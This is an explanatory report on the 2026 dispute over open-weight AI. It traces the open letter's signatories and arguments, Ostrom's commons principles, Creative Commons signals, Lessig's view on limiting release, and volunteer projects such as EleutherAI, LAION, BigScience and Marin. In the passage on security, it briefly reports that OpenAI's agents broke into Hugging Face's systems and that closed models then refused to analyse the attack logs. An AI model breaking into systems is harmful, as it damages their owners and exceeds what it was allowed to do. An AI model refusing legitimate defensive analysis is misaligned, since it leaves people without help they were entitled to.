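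On Monday 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on a possible ban. Most of its evidence concerned the previous year, when officials had considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. The Commerce Department could have put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation had stopped all of these plans, but some of them had since left, and sources told Axios that the idea was gaining support again. One source expected slower measures, such as procurement rules and public pressure, rather than an outright ban. Another said that leading AI laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on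 open-source models every few months. Anthropic says that it has never advocated one.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, then accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable on a large scale to build the model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for such cases. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration was also defending open-weight models and ordinary distillation.

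According to Notebookcheck, a Moonshot employee replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July, leaving only two weeks to collect its answers and train K3. But Anthropic already had customers for Fable in June, when it shut the model off, which weakens Moonshot's argument. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought it too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's. On 23 July, British and American government testers found K3 well behind the leading models in cyber capabilities. An analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations put the gap at about six months.

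The open letter appeared the next day, Friday 24 July, and Moonshot published K3's weights on Monday as planned. By early August the White House had left open models out of its voluntary arrangement for testing new models before release. It had still not decided what to do about Chinese ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### Who signed the letter

Microsoft organised the letter, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. As of 24 July, its 25 signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and several developers of open-weight models, such as Mistral and Reflection. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed.

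Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend of 25 and 26 July, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Anthropic published its own position on 27 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft put it at more than 270 the next day. By then the list included Amazon, the chip makers AMD and Intel, and companies that mainly buy technology, such as Uber and Spotify.

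Some of these organisations connect the letter directly to the older movement. The Linux Foundation and Mozilla, which grew out of Netscape's 1998 release, were among the first 25 signatories. Red Hat and WordPress.org signed later, as did EleutherAI, which made one of the few language models to pass OSI's trial. The list of 3 August did not include Ai2, or OSI and the Free Software Foundation, which maintain the definitions of open-source and free software, although this is the letter that relies most heavily on the history of that software. Their absence doesn't show that they opposed the letter, and OSI later praised open weights while asking for more.

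### Five arguments borrowed from software

Microsoft and the other signatories first argue that open weights widen access, because a startup or university can build on an advanced model without training its own. Programmers have long made the same case for reusing code, since nobody should have to write an operating system to write an application. The argument applies well to training a model but less well to running one. Open weights make access cheaper but seldom free, because a large model needs costly chips to answer every question, whereas another copy of Linux costs almost nothing to run on a computer you already own.

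The signatories' argument about competition comes from the open-source rule that anyone, including the original author's rivals, may sell the same program. If several companies can host one model, a customer can leave a host that charges too much. The signatories also expect more competition in chips, cloud services and applications. But the licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open require a separate agreement from large hosting companies, which are best placed to undercut the developer. Whether open weights reduce concentration also depends on who owns the chips and data.

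The argument for customer control is the closest to the original free software argument. The signatories say that an organisation with its own copy can keep its data private, adapt the model and avoid dependence on one supplier. Stallman made a similar promise in 1985, when he said GNU's users could hire anyone they liked to change it. Anthropic's sudden withdrawal of Fable in June gave businesses a recent reason to care about this control, and Willison thinks it explains some of the signatories' concern about government restrictions. The two arguments differ in whose control is at stake. A hospital that runs its own model gains control over it, but the patients whose records go through that model do not. The difference is smaller than it looks because Stallman would probably count the hospital as the user, though he would also want every individual with a copy to have the same freedoms.

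The letter's signatories argue that transparency is more secure than obscurity, restating Raymond's claim that faults are easy to find when enough people look at the code. Weights are much harder to read than code, so the claim needs separate evidence for weights. The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and must be free to run them. Hugging Face had just faced this problem after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Closed models refused to analyse the attack logs, so it used an open model instead. The signatories concede that a developer cannot control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace.

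Their defence of distillation is the most surprising part, as Willison noticed. They place it in a tradition of learning from existing technology that goes back to the beginnings of open source. The comparison is only partly right, because open-source programmers build on code whose authors have given permission, while a company that distils a closed model may be breaking the seller's terms. GNU is a better precedent. Stallman designed it to be compatible with Unix and wrote it without Unix's code, so the free software movement began by copying what an existing program did, which is an old and respectable practice. But Stallman's programmers had to write every part themselves, whereas a distiller gets much of the work from the older model's answers.

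The signatories do not defend all distillation; they accept that unlawfully extracting value from closed models is a legitimate concern and want specific legal remedies for it. Kratsios made nearly the same distinction, so the letter's dispute with the White House is narrower than it seems. The signatories mention neither Moonshot nor China, so they do not say whether they think K3 involved unlawful extraction.

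### What changed on the way from software

The signatories define open-weight models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". That covers the first two of the four freedoms, to run a program and to study and change it. It leaves out the freedoms to share original and altered copies, although Stallman started GNU because he wanted to share programs. The definition also sets no licence requirements, so it would admit a model whose terms ban commercial use or whose developer can change the rules later. It doesn't require copyleft either, so people who improve an open-weight model don't have to let others use the improvement. The signatories present the ability to "own that value" as an attraction.

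The signatories mention training data only in their requests to government. They ask for public investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and for more computing power for startups and researchers, but they do not offer to publish their own data. Their letter therefore supports less openness than even OSI's definition of open-source AI, which requires a detailed description of the data and the complete training code.

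The signatories also credit "open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s, although the term dates from 1998. The people challenging closed code in the 1980s were mostly Stallman and his colleagues, whose argument was about freedom. Using the later name lets the signatories claim the movement's history without its moral demands. OSI's founders adopted the name partly for this purpose.

The letter's main addition is national leadership, since neither the Free Software Definition nor the Open Source Definition favours any country. The signatories argue that open weights will extend American influence and make American institutions more independent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, saw a difficulty with this argument because Xi Jinping had also defended openness in AI, and opposed stretching the idea of national security, at a conference in Shanghai a week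 earlier. Chinese models offer the same practical benefits the letter describes, and Kimi K3 meets its definition of an open-weight model. An American hospital that wants a cheap model on its own servers may do best with a Chinese one. The signatories warn against "premature restrictions on open models" without saying whether that includes foreign models. Zuckerberg was clearer in August, when he opposed restricting access to foreign models and argued that the government should make it easier for American developers to compete.

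### The signatories' interests

Many of the signatories would make money if governments took their advice. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, pointed out that wider use of open models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers that most businesses would use to run large models, and public money for computing power would probably reach some of the same companies. This is an example of Spolsky's rule, with the model as the product that should become cheap. The companies are less keen to open their own products. Nvidia does not publish its chip designs, Microsoft keeps most of the Windows source code private, and Meta, which signed in July, kept Muse Wonder closed in October.

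Commercial interest predicts some of the signatures better than others. Axios found that the industry was dividing along economic lines, yet Google and OpenAI sell closed models and signed anyway. They may have signed because doing so was easy, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing anything. They may also sincerely believe that closed and open models can coexist, as Huang says he does. Anthropic has a commercial reason not to sign, because cheap open models compete with the service it sells, so pointing to commercial interest can discredit both sides.

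A claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. IBM supported Linux to sell servers, but Linux was just as useful to everyone else. Many of the later signatories are customers who want cheaper AI, so the letter's argument about access coincides with their own interest. Some critics of closed AI who don't sell chips make similar arguments. Governments should therefore test the claims about competition and security against evidence, whoever makes them.

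Knowing companies' interests helps in judging how long their support for open weights will last. Stallman argues that users deserve the four freedoms even when this is bad for business, but a company that releases weights to help sell something else may stop when circumstances change, as Meta did in April 2026. People who had downloaded its Llama models could keep using them, but they had no right to Meta's next model. Linux's users are better protected, because many companies maintain it and any of them could continue if the others left. No comparable group of companies yet jointly trains and shares a frontier model.

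## The commons view: shared resources need shared governance

The companies that depend on Linux also maintain it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying similar arrangements among farmers, herders and fishers. She shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics for showing that these arrangements often work. Other scholars have since applied her findings to knowledge and AI.

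Ostrom was answering the biologist Garrett Hardin, who argued in 1968 that people who share a resource will ruin it. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner $100 while doing $150 worth of damage to the grazing. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, or $15, and so gains $85, though the ten herders together lose $50. Every herder has the same reason to add a cow. Hardin concluded that only private ownership or outside coercion could prevent this.

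Ostrom found that real shared pastures, unlike the one Hardin imagined, usually have rules. In Törbel, a Swiss village she discussed in *Governing the Commons* (1990), only villagers could use the common pasture, and nobody could send more cows to it in summer than they could feed through the winter. In *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), the published version of her Nobel lecture, Ostrom also reported that people in experiments took less from a shared resource, and earned more together, if they could simply talk to one another.

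Ostrom drew eight design principles from institutions that had lasted a long time. As Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, sets them out, they are roughly these:

1. Boundaries: everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
2. Fit: the rules suit local conditions, and what members take bears some relation to what they contribute.
3. Collective choice: most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
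4. Monitoring: the people who check on the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties depend on how serious the offence is.
6. Conflict resolution: members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Right to organise: governments do not challenge the community's right to make its own rules.
8. Nested levels: in a large system, small groups run their own affairs within bigger ones.

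*A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) examined 91 studies and found these principles well supported, though it proposed some rewording. The principles give AI developers a good checklist, but the evidence comes from natural resources such as forests and fisheries, so it doesn't show that an AI model governed by them would last.

### From pastures to culture

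Hardin confused open access, where anyone can use a resource and no rules apply, with a commons, whose members make and enforce rules. The difference matters for AI because a model can be easy to get without being a commons. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but Moonshot alone wrote its licence and decides what goes into the next version.

Copying knowledge does not use it up the way grazing uses up grass. Ostrom and Charlotte Hess argued in 2007 that knowledge can still be a commons, because people have to collect, check and store it, and the labour and servers for this are limited. An encyclopedia, for example, can run short of editors.

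Lawrence Lessig, a law professor now at Harvard, had already applied the word "commons" to culture in *The Future of Ideas* (2001). He worried that longer copyright terms and technical locks were closing off books, songs and films that people would once have been free to build on. That same year he helped found Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes standard licences for sharing creative work. Authors who use these licences keep their copyright but let anyone copy the work as long as they give credit, and can add other conditions, such as a ban on commercial use.

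Creative Commons drew directly on free software. Lessig also served on the Free Software Foundation's board, and the ShareAlike condition in some Creative Commons licences works like copyleft. But other Creative Commons licences forbid commercial use or altered versions, restrictions that the four freedoms rule out. The link to Ostrom is looser, because Lessig valued a commons mainly for letting people use it without asking permission, which is closer to open access than to Törbel's pasture.

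Wikipedia is a better match for Ostrom's principles. It began under a Free Software Foundation licence and moved to a Creative Commons one in 2009, so anyone may copy its articles, but people who edit them must follow rules written by volunteers. The volunteers also check one another's changes and block persistent vandals, often for longer each time. On the English Wikipedia, an elected committee hears the worst disputes. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the servers, leaves nearly all of this to the editors.

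### When shared work became training data

In 2019 it emerged that IBM had built a dataset for training facial recognition systems, largely from Creative Commons-licensed photographs on Flickr. Creative Commons replied that copyright was "not a good tool to protect individual privacy". Its chief executive, Anna Tumadóttir, still defends that view in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026). The photographers had given strangers permission to copy their pictures, but few could have had this use in mind, and the people in the pictures may not have agreed to anything.

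Language models raised the same problem on a much larger scale, and courts have not settled what the law allows. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) lists an American decision that Anthropic's training was fair use and another that training by the legal research company Ross was not. One German case allowed a non-profit body to collect works for AI datasets, while another found that OpenAI had infringed copyright by storing song lyrics in its model and reproducing them. Where the law allows training without permission, licence conditions cannot restrict it. Hollich therefore warns that stricter licences hinder human users and do little to stop AI companies.

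Many open-source advocates see little wrong with companies using shared work. Their definition of open source forbids discrimination against any field of use, and a Wikipedia article is still available after a company trains on it. Commons advocates focus on the people who maintain the resource. According to Creative Commons' *Advancing CC Signals* (2026), automated access, mostly by commercial AI developers, puts unsustainable demands on the libraries and other institutions that maintain large collections. Those institutions pay for the servers, while the developers keep most of the revenue.

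The commons can also lose contributions. *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes programmers who use a closed coding agent to work on free software. Each time a programmer corrects the agent or explains what a good answer looks like, the company that owns the agent may gain useful training data. Some of that knowledge might once have gone into a public forum such as Stack Overflow, where other programmers could read it.

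Open Future, a European think tank, had already named this pattern the "paradox of open" in 2021. Its founders, Paul Keller and Alek Tarkowski, argued that openness can both challenge concentrated power and increase it. A free resource is most useful to whoever has the most computers, data and customers to combine it with, so giving everyone the same permission can widen the gap between the largest users and the rest. The commons tradition differs from open source mainly on this point, which implies that publishing more will not always reduce concentration.

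Restricting everything has drawbacks too. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) gives several examples of owners imposing restrictions in self-defence. News publishers block bots, which also keeps out archivists. X charges for access to its data, which shuts out researchers. The ACM, a society of computer scientists, recommends a licence that forbids commercial use and altered versions. These barriers affect both universities and AI companies, but AI companies can better afford to pay for access.

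The open movement has not agreed on a response. Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) reports that some members consider any attempt to control AI uses beyond copyright "a betrayal", while others think it essential. Both sides can appeal to the movement's past. Creative Commons wrote its licences to give no control beyond copyright, but people shared their work expecting credit and some return.

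### CC signals

Creative Commons' own answer is CC signals, which it proposed in June 2025. The idea was that the steward of a large collection, such as a museum or newspaper archive, would attach a short machine-readable statement to it. The statement named a type of machine use, such as AI training, and the terms on which the steward allowed it. Creative Commons offered four sets of terms, all of which required credit:

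| Signal | What the AI developer must do |
|---|---|
| Credit | At a minimum, cite the dataset, and link to the collection in any answer that draws directly on it |
| Credit + Direct Contribution | Also give the steward money or help, in proportion to the use and the developer's means |
| Credit + Ecosystem Contribution | Also support the wider commons in the same proportion |
| Credit + Open | Also make the AI system open, for instance by meeting OSI's definition of open-source AI |

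The last row cites the definition that OSI had published eight months earlier, so open-source standards were influencing the commons movement in turn. It also counts releasing a model's weights and code as a way for a developer to give something back.

The original signals depended on developers' goodwill, except where the steward had copyright to rely on. Creative Commons called them "manners for machines" and pointed to robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a website to leave alone and that most crawlers respected for many years. Verhulst's *A New Social Contract for AI?* welcomed the proposal as a form of soft governance. But an AI company that has already copied a collection has less to lose by ignoring the signals than a search engine had by ignoring robots.txt, because the search engine risked losing the cooperation of the sites it sent visitors to.

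Creative Commons heard much the same from its own community and changed its approach. In April 2026 it accepted that preferences without enforcement do not shift power, and in May it announced work on legally enforceable terms for access to collections. By November, CC signals had become a standard contract for organisations that offer bulk access, such as dataset downloads. Organisations including the Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and Assessment and the Munch Museum met in Chicago that month to work on it. Creative Commons first planned to release a trial version in November 2025 and now expects to do so in early 2027.

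A contract avoids the weakness of the licences because it does not depend on whether copyright covers training. But it binds only those who agree to it, and a company that does not agree can still scrape the public pages or get the files from someone else. Stewards therefore need to offer something better than scraping. The Wikimedia Foundation already sells heavy users a fast, reliable feed of Wikipedia, while the articles stay free to copy. Creative Commons said in May that its new terms would exempt public interest uses, and someone will have to decide which uses qualify.

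Credit may prove harder to enforce than payment. In May, Creative Commons blamed the lack of attribution in AI systems on their designers' choices. By November, it had conceded that it is generally impossible to trace a language model's answer to a particular training source. Both statements can be true, but only the later one describes the models people use now. Systems that look up documents before answering can cite them, so a rule requiring credit has the best chance of working for those systems.

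### Trusts, cooperatives and public AI

Some proposals give people a say in how data that comes from them is used. In a data trust, members pool their data under a trustee who has a legal duty to act in their interests, as the trustee of an inheritance does. In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation, as they would a credit union. Patients could use either one to let a hospital train a model on their records but refuse an advertiser. The CARE principles are meant to help Indigenous communities claim a collective say over their data. These arrangements suit data that its owners still hold, but not text that companies copied from the web years ago.

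Shared infrastructure also needs an owner. Open Future's *CommonsDB Final Conference* (2026) describes a prototype European registry in which museums and authors had declared almost 6.5 million works free to reuse. The registry identifies each work from its content, so the declaration still applies when somebody copies the file elsewhere. The project beat its target of five million works but ended without settling who should run the registry, which its builders considered the harder question.

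Tan and colleagues think governments will have to do much of the work. Few volunteers can afford to run a large model, and what one hosting company learns from its users seldom reaches the others. Tan and colleagues compare this to a free library so vast that readers have to hire a guide to find a book, which shuts out anyone who can't pay.

Their alternative is public AI, meaning AI that governments support as they do roads and libraries. They want public money to run and refine models as well as train them, and they want people outside the big companies to have access. Universities, national laboratories and other publicly accountable bodies would host the models, and private firms would make commitments on openness and safety. European researchers have already trained many models on public supercomputers, but Tan and colleagues admit that splitting the machines among national language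 projects left no project with enough computing power for a frontier model.

Public AI would address the cost of running models better than any licence can, but it differs from a commons because a ministry that pays for the servers will usually set the rules. Garrido-Merchán's *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* blurs this difference. Its taxonomy sorts projects by what they share (data, computing power, models, evaluation tools or energy) and by which of Ostrom's eight principles they follow. The paper defines a commons as something that a community governs by its own rules, yet the taxonomy includes public supercomputers. The paper concedes that these are weak on collective choice, the principle that it says most sharply separates a commons from a firm or a regulator.

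Garrido-Merchán argues that sharing one part of AI achieves little while companies control the rest, since open weights that run on a few firms' chips do not change who holds power. Computing power is the hardest part to share because each chip can do only one job at a time and its owner can easily deny others access.

### BLOOM and Ostrom's principles

Garrido-Merchán uses BLOOM, which BigScience's volunteers trained on a French public supercomputer, as the example of a commons among models. BLOOM fit Ostrom's principles well while BigScience was building it, but poorly once people could download it.

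| Principle | During the project | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Met: a known group shared one dataset and one grant of computer time | Partly met: the licence defines the model, but almost anyone may use it |
| Fit | Mostly met: researchers gave their labour and France the computing | Not met: users owe nothing in return |
| Collective choice | Mostly met: participants worked out a charter and a licence among themselves | Not met: users have no vote on the terms |
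| Monitoring | Met: participants could follow the training | Not met: nobody can see what a private copy does |
| Graduated sanctions | Weak: participation was voluntary | Not met: a licensor can sue or do nothing |
| Conflict resolution | Partly met: working groups could settle disagreements | Not met: only the courts remain |
| Right to organise | Met: the state supplied a computer and left the group to run the project | Uncertain: the licence may fail if copyright does not cover weights |
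| Nested levels | Partly met: working groups operated within one project | Not met |

BigScience tried to keep some shared rules in force after BLOOM's release by banning harmful uses in the model's licence. Ostrom's communities had more than rules, however. In Törbel, for example, neighbours could check compliance by counting the cows. BigScience was also a temporary research workshop with no incorporated body behind it, so it is unclear who would spend years pursuing an offender.

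BLOOM shows that a large group can build a model by commons rules, but it is much weaker evidence that the same group can govern the model afterwards. OSI's volunteers rejected BLOOM because its licence restricts use, whereas by Ostrom's standards the problem is that nobody enforces those restrictions.

### Lessig's case for limits on release

In 2024 Lessig, who had done more than almost anyone to spread the idea of free culture, argued in *The Economist* that some AI models should not be freely available. The Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024) quotes him as saying that the benefit of open weights "must be weighed against the enormous risk of misuse". Pedro (2024), in a reader's summary titled *Should AI models be freely available by Lawrence Lessig*, reports that Lessig would put no limits on sharing a model's source code,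 training data and the code for running it, but would significantly restrict the weights. This is nearly the reverse of OSI's approach, which requires the weights but accepts a description of the data.

Lessig was blunter in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, where he compared an open-weight model to a bomb that its maker gives away and cannot defuse. He thought the models of the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk but worried about later ones. To people who said that openness had made software safer, he replied that nobody had tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country the bomb. The comparison overstates his case, because a nuclear weapon has few peaceful uses and he said that open models might be the only way for poor countries to get AI. His narrower point, that someone can believe in GNU and Linux without believing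 that every dangerous thing should be public, holds up better.

Lessig also backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols. The governor vetoed it. Lessig signed Bengio, Hinton and colleagues' *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) as the founder of Creative Commons, alongside three of the best-known computer scientists in the safety community. His signature is a documented link between the commons and safety camps, but only through one person, as Creative Commons itself did not sign.

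Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, defended SB 1047 on more modest grounds. He agreed that the government should not restrict access to open-weight models at that time, and insisted that the bill would not do so. Open-source licences have long disclaimed liability for faults, which he thought reasonable for ordinary losses. For mass casualties or damage above $500 million, he saw no reason to excuse software developers from the duty of reasonable care that other industries have. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, and he compared this to a circuit breaker, which makes an electrical product more attractive to buyers. The comparison works for a model on the developer's own servers, but Lessig noted that the duty covered only those models, so it would not have helped with copies that others had downloaded.

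Others with roots in the same movements disagreed. The day after that letter, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI wrote to the bill's sponsor that they shared its goals but had concerns about it. Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* argued that models contain and communicate ideas, so limits on sharing them interfere with the freedom of researchers and developers. Open Future added that this freedom is not absolute, which leaves room for limits on sufficiently dangerous models.

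In both the interview and the article, Lessig argues from danger and negligence law without appealing to Ostrom, but his arguments fit her way of thinking. A developer that releases a risky model gets the customers and the praise while everyone shares the danger, much as Hardin's herder keeps the profit from the extra cow. Ostrom's villagers dealt with that problem by limiting what each person could do. Someone who values a commons for its rules can support a limit on release without giving up their principles, which is harder for someone who values it because nobody has to ask permission.

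### Members and enforcement

Törbel's villagers knew who belonged to their community. A model used worldwide affects the people who run it, the people whose writing trained it and the people its users might harm. Many of them will never hear of one another. Ostrom's principle of nested levels partly addresses this problem. For example, speakers of a small language could govern recordings of their speech, and a consortium could govern the model that several such groups train together. Nested governance works best when the people who make a decision also bear its consequences. But if the consortium releases a model that helps criminals, the victims may live in countries that had no part in the decision.

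Enforcement is the more serious problem. A village can keep a cheat off the pasture, but a community of model developers controls only what it has not given away, such as its data, its computers and its next version. Wikipedia's editors cannot control copies of their articles either, but they don't need to, because most readers want the version that the editors keep up to date. A community that kept improving its model could refuse new versions to people who broke its rules. That might restrain a company that needs the latest model, but a criminal could manage with an old one.

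The community could also keep the weights on its own servers and let members use the model there. It could then monitor use, let members vote on the rules and suspend those who broke them. This form of structured access would meet more of Ostrom's principles than BLOOM does after release, but it would fail the tests of both the Free Software Foundation and OSI because users would have no copy to change or share. The members would also have to pay for the computers and decide whom to turn away.

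## Decentralised AI: building models through peer production

Volunteers wrote much of Linux and nearly all of Wikipedia on computers they already had. Some supporters of decentralised AI hope to build models the same way. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler gave the best-known explanation of why this approach worked for software, and his explanation also helps show why it is so hard for AI.

### Benkler's three conditions

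Economists traditionally recognised two ways to organise a large project. In a market, people choose work in response to prices, and in a firm, managers assign it. Many of the programmers who wrote Linux followed neither prices nor managers. Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, called this third way peer production. He thought its main advantage was that people usually know better than a manager what they are good at and what interests them. They sometimes misjudge themselves, so a project also needs a way to filter out bad work.

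Benkler's theory drew on the older movements. He thanked Stallman and Lessig for comments, cited Ostrom's work on the commons, and used the GPL as an example of a rule that protects a shared project.

He expected peer production to thrive in projects that meet three conditions:

- Modularity: the work divides into parts that people can produce independently.
- Small modules: most parts take so little time that even a weakly motivated person will do one.
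- Cheap integration: the project can check the parts and put them together at low cost.

In *The Economics of Social Production*, a chapter of his 2006 book *The Wealth of Networks*, Benkler contrasts successful peer production projects with attempts to write open textbooks. In one of the successes, tens of thousands of people mapped craters on Mars, five minutes at a time. Nobody needed to see anyone else's section of the map, and the organisers could average out mistakes. A school textbook has to follow official guidelines and be coherent from one chapter to the next, so each contribution was a big job, and many volunteers never finished theirs.

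Peer production assumes that ordinary people own the equipment. Benkler called that a "felicitous happenstance" of how the industry made computers. The industry could instead have built enormous supercomputers and sold their services to people with cheap terminals, which is close to how most people now use large AI models. Benkler never claimed that peer production would replace firms or always outperform them.

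### Which parts of a model volunteers can build

The four main jobs in building a language model meet these conditions to very different degrees. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, meets them least.

| Job | Does it divide into modules? | Are they small? | Is integration cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Yes, into single documents, translations or conversations | Yes, often a few minutes' work | Combining is cheap, but checking billions of items is not |
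| Evaluation | Yes, people can write test questions separately | Yes, though the testing software takes longer | Mostly, since one program can run all the tests |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, if people make separate versions | Sometimes, as one good graphics card can fine-tune a small model | Sharing versions is easy, but merging many into one better model is hard |
| Pretraining | Barely, because each step starts from the weights the last one produced | No, large models need many expensive chips | No, the machines must keep exchanging billions of numbers |

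Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, studied who does this work. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects, usually for 30 to 60 minutes each. They first looked for projects among the 250 most downloaded Hugging Face models that met their criteria. This search found no community projects, so they added some they already knew about. The sample therefore can't show how common such projects are, but it ranges from Meta to Masakhane, a grassroots group that works on African languages.

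Before release, small core teams did most of the work. Pretraining takes rare skills, and partners who join late can disrupt the plan. Some companies also keep their methods secret. A developer at SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, doubted that Poland had many more people who could do the training. The final fine-tuning before release was also mostly closed, although developers relied heavily on tests that other people had written. After release, far more people took part by fine-tuning models, testing them and improving the software. Linåker and colleagues compare this to Eric Raymond's cathedral, which a small group builds in private, and his bazaar, where anyone can join in. An open model project usually starts as a cathedral and becomes more like a bazaar once the weights are released.

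Linåker and colleagues consider data, like models, hard to divide, because someone has to fit all of it into one training pipeline. Collecting the data is easier to divide. More than 3,000 people contributed to Aya, a 101-language project run by the non-profit arm of the company Cohere, and speakers of neglected languages were especially keen. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a set of fine-tuning examples, and within three months outsiders had used it to train more than 130 models. As with Llama, the result was many separate models rather than one better one.

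In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied users on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. They used topic-sorting software to find relevant discussions among 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025, then closely read 134 of the posts with the most comments.

The forum's members often built on one another's unfinished work. One of them released a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but could not afford to train larger versions, so others donated computing power and trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. When updates to a popular program for running models kept breaking things, another member started a more stable version. Lee and colleagues found that members especially valued tools that worked with many models and would outlast any one of them. Nobody was in charge of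 this collaboration, which matches Benkler's theory more closely than anything else in either study.

Forum members disagreed about what "open" means. Some insisted on having the training data and code, while others thought the weights were enough because nobody on the forum could afford to repeat the training anyway. Members liked local models for their privacy and reliability, and because they could remove refusals. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online service. Members saw little danger in misuse, arguing that bad actors would exist with or without open models. The threads are good evidence of what enthusiasts believe, but people who join a forum about running models at home are unlikely to be the ones who worry most about them. Choosing the busiest threads may also have favoured arguments over discussion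 of everyday use.

### EleutherAI, LAION and BigScience

Three groups tried to build AI with volunteers from the start. EleutherAI began in July 2020 on the chat platform Discord, where Connor Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black wanted to reproduce OpenAI's closed model GPT-3. Its members first published the Pile, a training dataset of about 825 gigabytes, with a paper by 12 authors. Google lent them chips for their early models, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied the chips for GPT-NeoX-20B, which 17 authors released in 2022. It was one of the largest open models of its time, with 20 billion parameters, though GPT-3 had 175 billion.

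EleutherAI had several reasons for releasing its models. One of its developers told Linåker and colleagues that "we do not want knowledge to stay locked up". In *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, a 2021 post on EleutherAI's blog, Leahy argued that release would help safety, because researchers outside the rich laboratories needed large models to study their dangers. He also thought that well-funded people with bad intentions could build their own, since OpenAI had already shown it was possible. This was an early form of the argument from marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists.

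Leahy later became one of the best-known campaigners for limits on AI. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, and in 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. He has since argued for international limits on building AI more capable than people. He had earlier defended the release of a model that he thought added little danger, and that defence does not extend to every later model, so his position has changed less than it may appear. EleutherAI kept publishing models and later made the case for openness to NTIA.

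LAION, a German non-profit, formed in 2021 around Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher in Hamburg. Its best-known dataset, LAION-5B, contains links to 5.85 billion captioned images, and its paper has just 16 authors. Volunteers had lent their computers for an earlier dataset, while companies such as Stability AI helped to pay for LAION-5B. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on part of LAION-5B. LAION also organised OpenAssistant, in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated 161,443 messages in 35 languages for training chatbots. It won the German copyright case over collecting works for AI datasets.

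A small group could assemble LAION-5B because a program did the checking, mainly by testing whether each caption matched its image. Integration took little work partly because nobody looked at most of the images. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found that the dataset included more than 1,000 links to confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version the following year, but could not recall the copies that people already had.

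BigScience was much larger, with more than 1,000 people from 250 organisations working on BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that covers 46 human languages. France provided time on its Jean Zay supercomputer. Linåker and colleagues found that one company, Hugging Face, had the most influence over BLOOM, which earlier sections treated as a commons. Between 12 and 45 of its employees worked on the model full-time, only they dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and the company's chief science officer had the final say. Even so, an EleutherAI developer who had watched the project thought it had suffered from too many committees. BigScience did train many of its participants, some of whom took its code and methods to companies such as Mistral and Cohere.

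In each case the volunteers supplied data, code and ideas, while a company or government supplied most of the chips. Marin, a project with ten full-time staff at the research organisation Open Athena, works in the same way on a larger scale. It publishes its code, data and experiments as the work proceeds. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, describes a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are active for any one token, and a plan to train it on 18 trillion tokens. Marin also published a prediction of the finished model's test score so that outsiders could check it. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife donated the computing power, and pretraining was due to finish on 1 December. Anyone can watch development like this and suggest changes, but it still depends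 on a donor for computing power.

### Training over the internet

Some developers want to avoid donors by combining many people's chips over the internet. The simplest method copies what happens in a data centre:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model and a different batch of text.
2. Each one calculates how the weights should change to predict its own text better.
3. The participants exchange these changes and average them.
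4. They all apply the average, so their copies stay identical, and start again.

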